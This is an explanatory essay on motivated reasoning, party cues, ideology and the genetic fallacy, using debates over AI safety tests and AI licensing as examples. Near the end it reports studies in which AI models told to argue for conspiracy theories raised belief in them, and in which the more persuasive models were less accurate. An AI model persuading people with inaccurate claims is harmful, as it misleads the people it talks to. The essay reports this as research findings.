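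The bias persisted even though the link to numeracy disappeared. In three studies, McKenna and Dunning (2024) gave a total of 2,799 people numerical data on gun control. In the first two, participants again reached accurate conclusions more often when the data suited their politics. McKenna and Dunning had set out to investigate motivated numeracy but arrived at a different explanation. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs after new evidence with the beliefs that an unbiased calculation would give. People who thought more analytically came closer to the calculation, and there was little sign that analytic thinking magnified political bias.

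So there is no good reason to discount clever people's views of AI risk by assuming that they are especially good at fooling themselves. Cleverness may not protect them much either. Herd interprets the research as showing that intelligence and expertise usually leave the bias about the same size.

Knowing a lot about gun control is different from being good with numbers, so the failed replications may not conflict with Taber and Lodge's finding that the most knowledgeable students were also the most lopsided in how they judged evidence. Someone who has followed the debate for years remembers more counterarguments and has firmer expectations about what a sound study would find. *Reasoning about climate change* cites work in which the link between cognitive sophistication and partisan bias disappeared once researchers accounted for people's existing beliefs about the climate. The more reflective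 people had given those beliefs more weight.

### The same pattern without a wish

The main objection to most of the evidence so far is that people usually want their existing beliefs to be true. When a conservative rejects a study in favour of gun control, the study conflicts with both his wishes and his prior belief, and either could explain why he rejects it.

Numbers make the objection clearer. Two people read the company's favourable safety test, and both start out thinking it 50% probable that the system is safe. The trusting reader thinks that a safe system would produce such a result with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. The sceptical reader agrees about the 0.9. But he thinks that an unsafe system would produce the result with probability 0.8, perhaps because the test is easy or because companies seldom publish bad results. By Bayes' rule, each reader's new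 probability that the system is safe is:

Trusting reader: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

Sceptical reader: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 53%

The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the trusting reader it is 0.9/0.3, or 3, and for the sceptical reader it is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. The engineer and the campaigner could differ in this way, and both could be reasoning well from what they believe about company tests. To settle their dispute, they would have to find out how often unsafe systems pass this test, rather than what either of them hopes for.

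Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argue that this problem affects much of the research on climate opinion. People who want only an accurate answer, but who disagree about which sources are credible, would respond to climate news much as the participants in those studies did. Kahan has tried to avoid the problem by defining politically motivated reasoning more narrowly. Under his "Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm" (PMRP), reasoning is politically motivated when a person's group identity affects the likelihood ratio she gives to new evidence, whereas ordinary confirmation bias works through her prior belief. The distinction is useful, but an outsider who sees the trusting reader and the sceptical reader disagree still can't tell whether their likelihood ratios came from identity or experience.

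Even looking for flaws in unwelcome evidence can be reasonable. Suppose a safety test has an 80% chance of being sound, in which case it gives the right answer, and a 20% chance of being botched, in which case its result is a coin toss. If the test comes back "unsafe", a reader who was 95% sure that the system was safe should think a botched test more likely than an unsafe system. His probability that the test was sound should fall from 80% to 29%. A reader who thought safe and unsafe equally likely should stay at 80%. An experimenter who asked both to rate the test's quality would record a large gap and might call it motivated reasoning.

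By the same arithmetic, however, the confident reader's probability that the system is safe should fall from 95% to 68%. If he uses his prior belief to dismiss the test and stays 95% sure, the difference in priors doesn't justify his response. His prior may also have been partly a matter of luck. Herd remarks that it seems odd to call a process fully rational if two equally intelligent people end up disagreeing because of which evidence and which friends they happened to come across first.

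### Little's equivalence result

The political scientist Andrew Little proved a formal version of the objection in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (2021). He shows that for any person who cares both about accuracy and about reaching a particular conclusion, there is a possible "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", someone with no directional motive who would hold the same beliefs whatever evidence the two of them saw. He developed the argument in a 2025 article on telling motivated reasoning from Bayesian updating.

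The idea is easiest to see with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Without a wish, a person's new odds are her old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A simple way to add a wish is to multiply by a further number, W:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio × W

Suppose the engineer's experience supports even odds that the system is safe, but her wish triples them, so W is 3 and she says 75%. A colleague with no wish either way also says 75%, because he has seen several similar systems behave well. Both use the trusting reader's figures for the test. If the system passes, the odds for both rise from 3 to 9, which is 90%. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.7, and both drop to 30%. Their estimates will match after any test result, because the update is the same whether the starting odds of 3 came from a wish or from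 experience.

The result assumes that the wish favours the conclusion by the same amount whatever the evidence, as W does here. If the engineer's wish instead made her ignore failed tests and remember passed ones, her beliefs and her colleague's would diverge over time. The result also assumes that the observer doesn't know which beliefs the engineer's experience supports, or how strong the evidence is. Someone who knew that her experience supported only even odds could detect the wish at once.

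Within those limits, comparing how Democrats and Republicans respond to the same news can't show that either group is biased, but explaining their responses as Bayesian updating can't rule out bias either. Similarly, the engineer can't rule out her own bias by pointing out that an unbiased person might believe the same thing.

A wish that acts only like a prior belief is also fairly harmless in the long run. If the engineer and a pessimistic colleague agree on how to interpret each test, their beliefs will converge after enough tests. But there are few informative tests of whether advanced AI leads to catastrophe, so people's beliefs may not converge in time to help.

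### Separating the wish from the prior belief

To get around this problem, researchers have to break the usual link between what people want and what they expect. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, did this by sending people messages that would tell them nothing if they had no preferred answer. He asked about 1,000 Americans questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as crime, refugees and racial discrimination in hiring. For each question, participants gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and participants had to estimate the probability that the source was truthful.

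Since the participant thought "higher" and "lower" equally probable, a truthful source and a lying source were equally likely to send her either message. The likelihood ratio was therefore exactly 1, however strong her opinions were. If she had no preferred answer, she should trust both messages equally. But participants rated messages that favoured their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that went against it. The difference was clear on eight of the nine political topics, and it appeared again when Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants. Trust in messages on neutral topics fell in between. Participants even trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that would have corrected them.

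A 9-point gap is not very large. If it ran from 45.5% to 54.5%, the wish would have had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Such a wish would move the trusting reader from 75% to about 78%, much less than the 22 points that separate her from the sceptical reader. The effect could matter more over a long chain of judgements, and Herd argues that such biases compound when people forecast the effects of AI.

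Thaler's artificial messages make his design clean, but few people ever get news in that form. In a companion paper, *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), he uses the method to investigate which kinds of question produce the bias. He concludes that a pleasant answer isn't enough by itself. This counts against the simplest version of the reinforcement account, which predicts that people will avoid bad news of every kind. Hutmacher's group note that motivated reasoning tends to be stronger when a belief is central to a person's identity. If so, everyone's wish to survive may do little to bias estimates of AI risk, and being known as an optimist or a pessimist about AI may do more.

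Elections offer a more natural way to separate wishes from expectations, because people often expect the other side's candidate to win. *The Heart Trumps the Head* reports a study from the 2016 American presidential election. People gave more weight to new information when it favored the result they wanted, whether or not it matched what they had expected. The study found only limited evidence that prior expectations had a separate effect.

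*Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) found that policy preferences and prior beliefs both contributed to people's harsher judgments of research with unwelcome findings. In four studies with 4,010 participants, the researchers described a piece of politically relevant research and asked people to rate its methods, telling only some of them what it had found. They also asked separately whether people supported the policy in question and whether they thought it would work. Knowing that the findings were unwelcome lowered people's ratings of the methods well below those of participants who hadn't seen the findings. But as Hutmacher and colleagues point out, a person may say that a policy works because she likes it. She may also like it because she thinks it works, so asking the two questions separately can't fully separate preferences from beliefs.

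Random assignment deals with that difficulty because it can create a loyalty that people did not have before. In a 2026 study of how people judge misinformation, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski gave participants a personality test and told them, falsely, that their personality matched the character of a nation, such as France. The researchers had picked the nation at random, so participants assigned to different nations should not have differed in what they already believed about France. By Herd's account, participants still favoured claims that suited their assigned nation. The effect was statistically very clear but small, perhaps because people care little about a group they were assigned to a few minutes earlier.

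Motivation does explain some of the results in these experiments, but nobody can yet say how much of Ditto's average correlation it accounts for, because the studies use different scales and the tests that best isolate motivation rely on weak loyalties or unusual messages. Herd concludes that a good fraction of the effect, but not all of it, is probably real motivated reasoning. He admits that he relies partly on his theory of the brain because the direct evidence is limited.

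Motivation may also depend on what people are doing with the evidence. Little and Nunnari (2025) tested this in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* by changing the order in which people received information. The order makes no difference to a Bayesian, because multiplying the odds by 3 and then by 2 gives the same answer as multiplying by 2 and then by 3. But a person who already knows which conclusion she wants can filter the information that follows. In the first of two experiments, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered real ballot proposals. Some learned which party's politicians supported a proposal before reading a reason for or against it, and others learned this afterwards.

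People showed all the familiar signs of bias. They rated a reason about 10 points higher out of 100 when it agreed with their initial view, and they followed their party. But a party's endorsement had no more influence when it came first than when it came later. An ordinary study would have counted those ratings as motivated reasoning, but the more demanding test found no evidence of it. Little and Nunnari accept that their test would not detect a wish that affects judgment only in the way a prior belief does.

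In their second experiment, Little and Nunnari removed the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Participants who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. The difference was almost 12% among those who knew their side from the start. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists who spend their time arguing may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. So the engineer might read the safety test fairly until her company asks her to defend it on a panel.

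## What moves opinions more: ideology, loyalty to a group, or argument?

Experiments on motivated reasoning usually start with people who already favour a conclusion, so they don't explain how those people came to favour it. Suppose a government proposes requiring companies to have a licence to train very large AI systems, and the engineer opposes the plan. She may oppose it because she believes technology does best when governments leave it alone, because she has heard that her party is against it, or because she has read a good argument that licences would protect the biggest companies from competition. Researchers have tried to measure how much ideology, group loyalty and argument each contribute to opinions like hers. Most of their evidence comes from American party politics, so it is a less reliable guide to questions that parties ignore.

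### The case for ideology

Ideology, in the neutral sense of a connected set of ideas, explains more about the opinions of people who follow politics closely than about other people's. A politician's opinion on one issue predicts her opinions on others fairly well, and her opinions are stable. Converse inferred from voting records that about nine in ten members of Congress would take the same side of an issue if asked again two years later. Some ordinary citizens resemble politicians. Converse found that among people who cared about two issues, a person's position on one predicted their position on the other much better than it did in the public as a whole.

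Politicians could still have taken their connected opinions from their party. In a 2013 book, the political scientist Hans Noel examined which came first by recording the positions that American opinion writers took over more than a century. He found that liberal writers combined support for the welfare state with support for black civil rights well before Democrats in Congress did. In that case, the party seems to have adopted a set of ideas that already existed.

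The psychologist John Jost traces ideology to temperament. He argues that conservative ideas, which resist change and justify inequality, appeal to people with a strong need for certainty, safety and agreement with those around them. In 2003 Jost and his colleagues combined 88 samples from 12 countries, covering nearly 23,000 people. Conservatism had an average correlation of 0.34 with intolerance of ambiguity and −0.32 with openness to new experience. If Jost is right, two people could read the same articles about licensing AI and form different opinions because of their temperaments, even if neither knew where any party stood.

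Later research supports only part of this. In a 2023 meta-analysis with more than 187,000 participants, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that social conservatives tended to think more rigidly. The link with economic conservatism was small and inconsistent, and it was not statistically significant outside the United States. They also found that earlier studies had overestimated the link, partly because some questionnaires mixed political opinions into their measures of personality. Ariel Malka and colleagues had reported in 2014 that in many countries, people who want security and certainty are conservative about culture but lean left on the economy. So temperament may explain why somebody dislikes changes in family life, but not why American conservatives also want low taxes.

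### How few people reason from principles

Most people may not have an ideology, which is the bigger problem with using ideology as a general explanation. In 1956 Converse and his colleagues asked a national sample of Americans to assess the parties and candidates in their own words, then sorted the answers by the kind of standard each person used.

| How people judged parties and candidates | All adults | Voters |
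|---|---|---|
| By an abstract standard, usually liberal against conservative | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Mentioned such a standard, but relied on it little or seemed unsure of it | 9% | 12% |
| By which groups would gain or lose | 42% | 45% |
| By whether times had been good or bad, or by a single policy | 24% | 22% |
| Without any reference to policy | 22.5% | 17.5% |

One man called himself a strong socialist because socialists stood up for working people against the rich, but he also felt strongly that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse thought the man would have answered differently if the question had mentioned what socialists were expected to want. When interviewers returned to the sample in 1960, 37% couldn't say what "liberal" and "conservative" meant.

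People's answers also changed a lot. On a typical policy question, only about thirteen in twenty people took the same side in two interviews two years apart, and ten in twenty would have done so by flipping coins. Converse proposed that the public contains some people with fixed opinions and others who answer more or less at random. If s is the share with fixed opinions, then:

share on the same side twice = s + (1 − s)/2

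For thirteen in twenty, or 65%, s is only 30%. He could test the model more strictly because people were interviewed three times. If they had gradually changed their minds, their second answers should have predicted their third better than their first answers did, but both predicted the third equally well. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and power. Fewer than a fifth of people seemed to have a real opinion on that question. The model fitted other questions less well, probably because some people had changed their minds for a reason.

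Critics replied that the questions might be at fault, since someone with a settled view of the government's role in the economy can still give an odd answer to a badly worded question. Averaging a person's answers to many questions on the subject should largely cancel out the odd ones. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder did this in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) and found that the averaged policy views were much more stable than single answers, sometimes nearly as stable as party loyalty. The averages also predicted votes for president much better.

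But averaging cancels random variation from any source, including people who make up an answer on the spot. If bad questions caused the instability, everyone's answers should be about equally unstable. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tested this using a survey that asked the same Americans four economic questions in 1972 and 1976, and also asked where the presidential candidates stood on each. People who placed the candidates correctly on all four questions had very stable views, with a correlation of 0.88 between the two years. For people who placed them correctly on none, the correlation was 0.36, even after averaging. General knowledge of politics made much less difference. Freeder and colleagues found the same pattern in other American and British surveys, and estimated that only about 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many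 policy issues.

These estimates allow for more real opinion than the 1956 interviews suggested, but they don't show that ideology is the general explanation. People who knew where the parties stood had stable views mainly when they agreed with their own party. Someone who reasons from principles should have stable views whether or not her party agrees with her. But a person who cares about an issue may learn where the parties stand and join the one that shares her view, and Freeder and colleagues take no position on which came first.

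### Following the party

Experimenters can test whether people follow their party by varying what they are told their party supports. Political scientists use the term "party cue" for information about where a party or its leaders stand. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen gave strongly partisan students a made-up newspaper report about a welfare plan. One version of the plan offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus food stamps, housing subsidies and college tuition, more than any real American programme offered. The other offered $250 a month and few extras, and cut families off for life after 18 months. Each report said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse.

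Liberals rated the plan 5.46 out of 7 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Whether the plan was generous or harsh made no overall difference to either group's ratings. When Cohen asked what had influenced them, the students said they had given most weight to the details of the plan and their own philosophy of government, and much less to what the typical Democrat or Republican believes. In his four studies, participants denied that their party had influenced them but thought it would influence other people, especially their opponents.

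The result is striking, but the experiment's conditions favoured a strong effect of loyalty. Cohen had selected students with strong views, he analysed only 72 of them, and few real bills divide the parties so sharply. The reports also quoted politicians from both parties giving reasons for their positions, so the students received arguments along with the cue. The students also paid some attention to the content. They liked the generous plan better when Republicans backed it and tended to like the harsh one better when Democrats did, perhaps because they trust politicians who depart from their party's usual position.

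Cohen also found that a cue changes what people think a policy is. A Republican may picture a job-training programme teaching useful skills if he hears that his party supports it, and giving money away if he hears that Democrats do. Relying on the cue could be sensible when the details are vague, because politicians who share his values have probably looked at the programme more closely than he has, but it is harder to defend when he has the details in front of him. Cohen expected cues to be strongest when a policy is ambiguous and the group has some connection to the subject, and weakest on issues like abortion, where people already know what is at stake.

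In real elections, voters often agree with their candidate about policy. They may have chosen the candidate because of the policy, or they may have adopted the candidate's view. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz tested these explanations using surveys that interviewed the same people several times. In the 2000 American campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. If people vote on policy, those who already liked this idea should have moved towards Bush as they learned of his position. Lenz found instead that people mostly kept their candidate and changed their opinion of the idea. *Informed Voters Should See Psychiatrists* (YouGov, 2012), an article summarizing his book, reports the same tendency in British, Canadian and Dutch elections. Voters usually seemed to choose candidates for other reasons, such as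 the state of the economy.

The article also presents evidence from a single poll. Among people who knew where the candidates stood on abortion, 74% of those who thought it should always be legal approved of how Barack Obama had handled the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14% of those who thought it should never be legal. The roughly 40% of people who didn't know the candidates' positions showed no such pattern. Lenz concludes that voters were adjusting their opinions to match their votes. This is weaker evidence than his repeated interviews, because people's answers about how Obama handled the war partly reflect what they think of Obama. Some voters may have liked him because of his abortion policy and then given him good marks for everything else.

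Party and ideology usually point the same way, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2019) separated them by using statements from Donald Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues. According to BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?*, the study surveyed 1,300 Americans, randomly divided into groups. One group answered policy questions that didn't mention Trump. Another group first learned of a liberal position he had taken, such as support for raising the minimum wage to more than $10 an hour, and another first learned of a conservative one. Strong Republicans and people who called themselves conservatives were among the most likely to follow him in either direction. Conservatives who support a higher minimum wage because Trump does are following him rather than their ideology. However, Trump may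 command unusual loyalty, so other leaders might have less influence.

Barber and Pope also found that people who knew little about politics were especially likely to follow the cue. This seems to conflict with the finding that the best-informed people are the ones whose opinions match their party's. The likely explanation is that well-informed people have often adopted their party's position long before the interview, so they learn nothing new from the cue. Their earlier loyalty will not show up in an experiment that records only what changes during the interview.

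### Allies first, reasons later

Group loyalty alone doesn't explain why groups with little in common end up on the same side. David Pinsof, David Sears and Martie Haselton proposed an explanation in 2023 called Alliance Theory. It holds that people choose allies who resemble them, who share their friends and enemies, or who are useful to them. They then defend those allies in predictable ways, such as excusing the harm their allies do, dwelling on the harm their allies suffer, and attributing a rival's success to luck or cheating. The result is a patchwork of moral principles that people apply to help their allies but not their rivals. On this theory, a political belief system is mostly rationalization, because people choose their allies first and adopt principles later to defend them.

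The theory explains why packages of opinion differ between countries and change over time, as when the American temperance movement changed allies. It has more trouble explaining people who choose their allies because of a principle, such as a lifelong opponent of abortion who joins whichever party wants to ban it. It also has trouble with Noel's liberal writers, who joined two causes together before the party did, although Pinsof's group could reply that the writers were building their own alliance. Inconsistency alone is weak evidence for the theory, because people also apply principles inconsistently when they haven't thought about them much. It would be better evidence if an alliance broke up while the facts stayed the same, and the former allies then dropped the principles they had used to defend each other, because that would show the principles had depended on the alliance.

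Most people don't work out these justifications for themselves. In an article published online in 2022, the philosopher Dan Williams argued that people get them from a "marketplace of rationalizations". He starts from Kunda's point that people need a respectable justification for a conclusion they want. Good justifications take time and skill to produce, so when many people want the same conclusion, others can gain money, attention or status by justifying it. Pundits and commentators compete to supply the best justifications. Competition should make their arguments cleverer and harder to refute, but it won't necessarily make them truer, because the audience isn't rewarding them for truth. The pundits may be completely sincere, since a market can reward whoever happens to believe what the audience wants to hear.

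Williams adds in Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works* that groups give status and trust to members who spread the group's beliefs, because giving up time to do so is a sign of loyalty. He objects to comparing bad ideas to viruses because the people who spread them often gain something by it. He also warns against assuming that everyone with a false belief is seeking these rewards, since some have seen misleading evidence or trusted the wrong people.

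Pundits who persuade their audience are hard to distinguish from pundits who tell it what it already believes, because the audience agrees with both. One test is how the audience reacts when a pundit says something unwelcome. When Fox News correctly projected on election night in 2020 that Joe Biden would win Arizona, many viewers were furious and some switched to a rival channel, Newsmax. Messages that later came out in a lawsuit showed Fox staff worrying about losing their audience. But David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found evidence that coverage also influences viewers. In 2020 they paid a random selection of regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month instead, and the viewers' factual beliefs changed, along with some of their political attitudes.

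### What arguments can do

Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) showed 4,531 American partisans messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite position. The leader's position often moved opinions more than the message did. Yet the message was about as persuasive to people who knew the leader disagreed with it as to those who weren't told, which suggests that loyalty didn't make people refuse to listen. People seemed to treat the argument and the leader's opinion as two separate pieces of information and add them up.

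In experiments with more than 10,000 people and 52 issues, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter found that corrections generally moved people towards the facts, even on issues where they seemed most likely to backfire. They were testing an older worry that arguments could make people more confident in false beliefs. This backfire effect had appeared in a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which conservatives who read that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more confident that Iraq had had them.

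But people can accept a fact without changing their opinion. Wood and Porter later worked with Nyhan and Reifler to study corrections of claims that Trump made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' beliefs about crime, for example, became more accurate, but they liked him just as much as before. Their support probably didn't depend much on the claims about crime, though some may also have had other reasons for still liking him as much.

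Argument can weaken belief even in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists thought people hold to satisfy needs, such as a need to feel in control. In 2024 Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. Participants then had a short conversation with OpenAI's AI model GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to that evidence. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. Most kept some belief in the theory, but a change of this size that lasts two months is rare in research on persuasion.

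Costello's group then tested whether the facts were the reason people changed their minds. A conversation with the AI worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so they weren't simply deferring to a machine. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without using facts or evidence, most of the effect disappeared. These results suggest that participants had believed the theories partly because nobody had answered the particular evidence they had for them.

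But false claims presented as facts can also persuade people. In experiments circulated in early 2026, Costello and colleagues instructed an AI model to argue for conspiracy theories, and it raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against them. It became much less persuasive when they told it to use only accurate information. In a 2025 study of 19 AI models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with factual claims, and that the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems changed opinions more than champion debaters did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to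 donate real money, which is a more demanding test than asking people to rate their agreement.

The participants in these experiments had agreed to listen, an advantage that arguments outside the laboratory usually lack. The results show how people respond to arguments they encounter, but people who can choose what to read may never see them.

### Why other people's arguments work better

If people are this responsive to arguments, it is odd that they are so bad at finding the flaws in their own. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think this is because reasoning evolved mainly to help people justify themselves and persuade others. Someone trying to persuade has no use for arguments against her own position, and it takes less effort to offer a quick argument and improve it only if someone objects. But a listener who accepts bad arguments gets misled, so Mercier and Sperber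 expect people to judge others' arguments more carefully than their own.

In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier tested this using the choice-blindness method, which Johansson and Hall had developed. Participants solved logic problems and wrote down their reasons. A few minutes later, they saw some of their own answers and reasons presented as another person's. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong. Discussion also helps people with the Wason card task. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of people working alone solved it, compared with about three quarters of small groups.

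Few political questions, though, have an answer that one person can prove to another, as a logic problem does. Taber and Lodge's students were also judging other people's arguments, and they were much harder on the ones they disagreed with. Mercier and Sperber argue that this is partly how reasoning is meant to work, since the people who disagree with an argument have the best reason to find its flaws. It works badly when everyone in a group agrees. If the engineer's colleagues already oppose licences, they have little reason to scrutinize her argument against them, and the same is true of a campaigner's colleagues who already want licences.

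New information may do more good than thinking harder on its own. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging people to think harder about politics did not measurably reduce the party's influence, possibly because they used the effort to find more reasons for the position they already had.

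### Which explanation fits which opinion

None of the three matters most in every situation, but the evidence gives some idea of when each is likely to. Experiments may underestimate the effect of ideology, because researchers can randomly assign a party cue or an argument in a few minutes but can't randomly assign a person's principles, which may take years to form.

The engineer has probably thought about technology and government for years, so her principles may well explain her opposition to licences. Principles may well explain the opinions of people who follow politics closely too, especially on old questions where they know what their principles imply. But many of them first learned from a party or from friends which opinions go together, so ideology and loyalty are hard to separate in the most ideological people.

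A voter who has never thought about licensing AI will find the details of the proposal hard to judge, and almost any general principle could support either side. A believer in free markets might oppose licences as unnecessary regulation, or support them because reckless companies impose risks on everyone else. If the leaders of her party take a clear position, she will probably move towards it and later sincerely say that the details persuaded her. If the parties are internally divided or say nothing, she has no cue to follow and may have only arguments to rely on.

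Arguments still have some effect when the cue is strong. In Tappin's experiment, arguments added to the leader's influence or subtracted from it. They should change opinions most when they answer the specific reasons a person relies on, as the AI conversations did. But a single message usually has a small effect, while a party can repeat its position for years. Its supporters may then see few opposing arguments. Americans' opinions about AI have already begun to divide by party, so voters are increasingly likely to hear a party's position before a good argument.

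## If a belief has a suspect origin, is it less likely to be true?

Suppose the engineer argues against licences at a public meeting, and a man in the audience replies that her employer would have to apply for one. He may well have found the cause of her opinion. But she argued that licences would protect the biggest companies from competition. Whether that is true depends on the terms of the licence and the state of the market, not on her salary.

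Philosophers call his reply a genetic fallacy, which means judging a belief by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, thinks the term probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s, when it referred to confusing a scientific theory's logical structure with its history. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, connects it to the distinction between how people discover an idea and how they justify it, which philosophers have widely accepted since Hans Reichenbach's 1938 work. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its tail, but chemists accept the structure because of experiments.

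A bad origin can make a true belief look disreputable. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) recounts that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and that German scientists were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries later considered bans, the tobacco industry publicized this history, although it had no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer.

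A belief's admirable origin can mislead people too. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control even though it costs her campaign donations. Voters may admire her courage, but her courage doesn't make her position correct.

### Bulverism

In the 1940s C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, coined the name "Bulverism" for a common form of the fallacy, in which someone assumes that an opponent is wrong and explains how he came to make the mistake, without refuting him. The name comes from Ezekiel Bulver, a boy Lewis imagined in an essay collected in *God in the Dock* (1970). Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and hears his mother answer, "Oh you say that because you are a man." He concludes that nobody needs to refute an opponent. Lewis complained that Freudians dismissed views in this way by pointing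 to complexes, and Marxists by pointing to class interests.

Lewis compared a disputed belief to a bank balance. If a man does his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money, somebody who suspects wishful thinking can find out only by checking the sum. The man's wishes don't matter if the sum is right. They may explain a mistake, but only after somebody has found one. Lewis added that both sides can argue as Bulver does. An atheist can say that comfortable clergymen had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in heaven, and a Christian can reply that modern people have every reason to hope that nobody will judge them.

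Lewis went too far in claiming that studying the man's psychology can never settle anything. Suppose nobody else can see the accounts, and the man has overestimated his balance in each of the past ten years. His friends would be sensible to expect a smaller balance than he reports.

### When the belief is the evidence

The man at the meeting would have had a better point if the engineer had given no argument and said only that people who build AI systems think licences are unnecessary. She would then have been offering their belief as evidence, and the strength of such evidence depends on where the belief came from.

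Klement's main examples are of this kind. If he believes that the cat is on the mat because he sees it there in daylight from a few feet away, the belief is probably true, since beliefs formed that way nearly always are. People can argue like this even when they have forgotten where a belief came from. Klement imagines feeling sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens without remembering how he came to think so. He could still argue that the best explanation of his confidence is that he once learned it from a reliable source. Others can reply to this kind of argument by saying that the belief has some other explanation. Klement points out that such a reply can look very much like a textbook genetic fallacy and still be relevant. Similarly, the legal scholar Charles Barzun argues that the history of a principle properly matters in legal reasoning that relies on authority.

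A likelihood ratio shows how much confidence a listener should lose on learning that an opinion has a suspect origin. Suppose he thinks it 50% probable that licences are unnecessary, and treats the engineer's opinion that they are unnecessary as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. He moves to 80%. He then learns that anyone in her job would say the same whatever the facts were. Her opinion now has a likelihood ratio of 1, so he should go back to 50%. To go lower, he would need to think that people in her job call licences unnecessary more often when they are needed than when they aren't. Klement calls such sources "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare. One of his few examples is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything his parents believe.

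Klement compares wishful thinking to a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. It is right half the time, so he says that learning a belief came from one is no evidence that the belief is false. This is correct, but the belief is still only as probable as the other evidence makes it, and a surprising claim may be very improbable. If the toy answers that a volcano will erupt in London tomorrow, the probability of an eruption stays what it was before anyone asked, rather than becoming 50%.

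### Beliefs that come from an upbringing

People can also discover that one of their own beliefs has a suspect origin. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (not the Cohen who studied party cues) gave an example in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). As a student at Oxford, he and most of his fellow students accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. Analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true because of what words mean, while synthetic truths depend on how the world is. At Harvard, where he could have gone instead, many students followed W. V. Quine in rejecting the distinction. Cohen realized that he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone there. He had arguments for his view, but so did the Harvard students, and having studied at Oxford was no reason to think his were better.

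Cohen thought the same problem affected religious and political convictions, including the ones he had absorbed from his communist family in Montreal. He imagined twins separated at birth, one of whom grows up a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet, each has to admit that she would probably believe what her sister believes if they had swapped places. Jones's Baptist is in the same position, and so is an engineer who could easily have taken a job with a group that campaigns for licences.

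In "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010), the philosopher Roger White argued that discoveries like Cohen's rarely create a special problem. If the Oxford graduate begins to doubt, it is usually for a more familiar reason, such as that equally able people have considered the same arguments and disagree with him. Their disagreement would trouble him just as much if he had no idea what caused it. White seems right, but the cause can still affect how much the disagreement should count. If a hundred Harvard graduates all took their view from Quine, they don't amount to a hundred independent judgements, and neither do a hundred Oxford graduates who took theirs from the same few tutors.

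Sometimes a belief's origin is clearly enough reason to doubt it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo, and another that makes them believe he lost. If a woman learns that she believes he lost only because somebody slipped her the second pill, she should stop being sure of it, even though he did lose.

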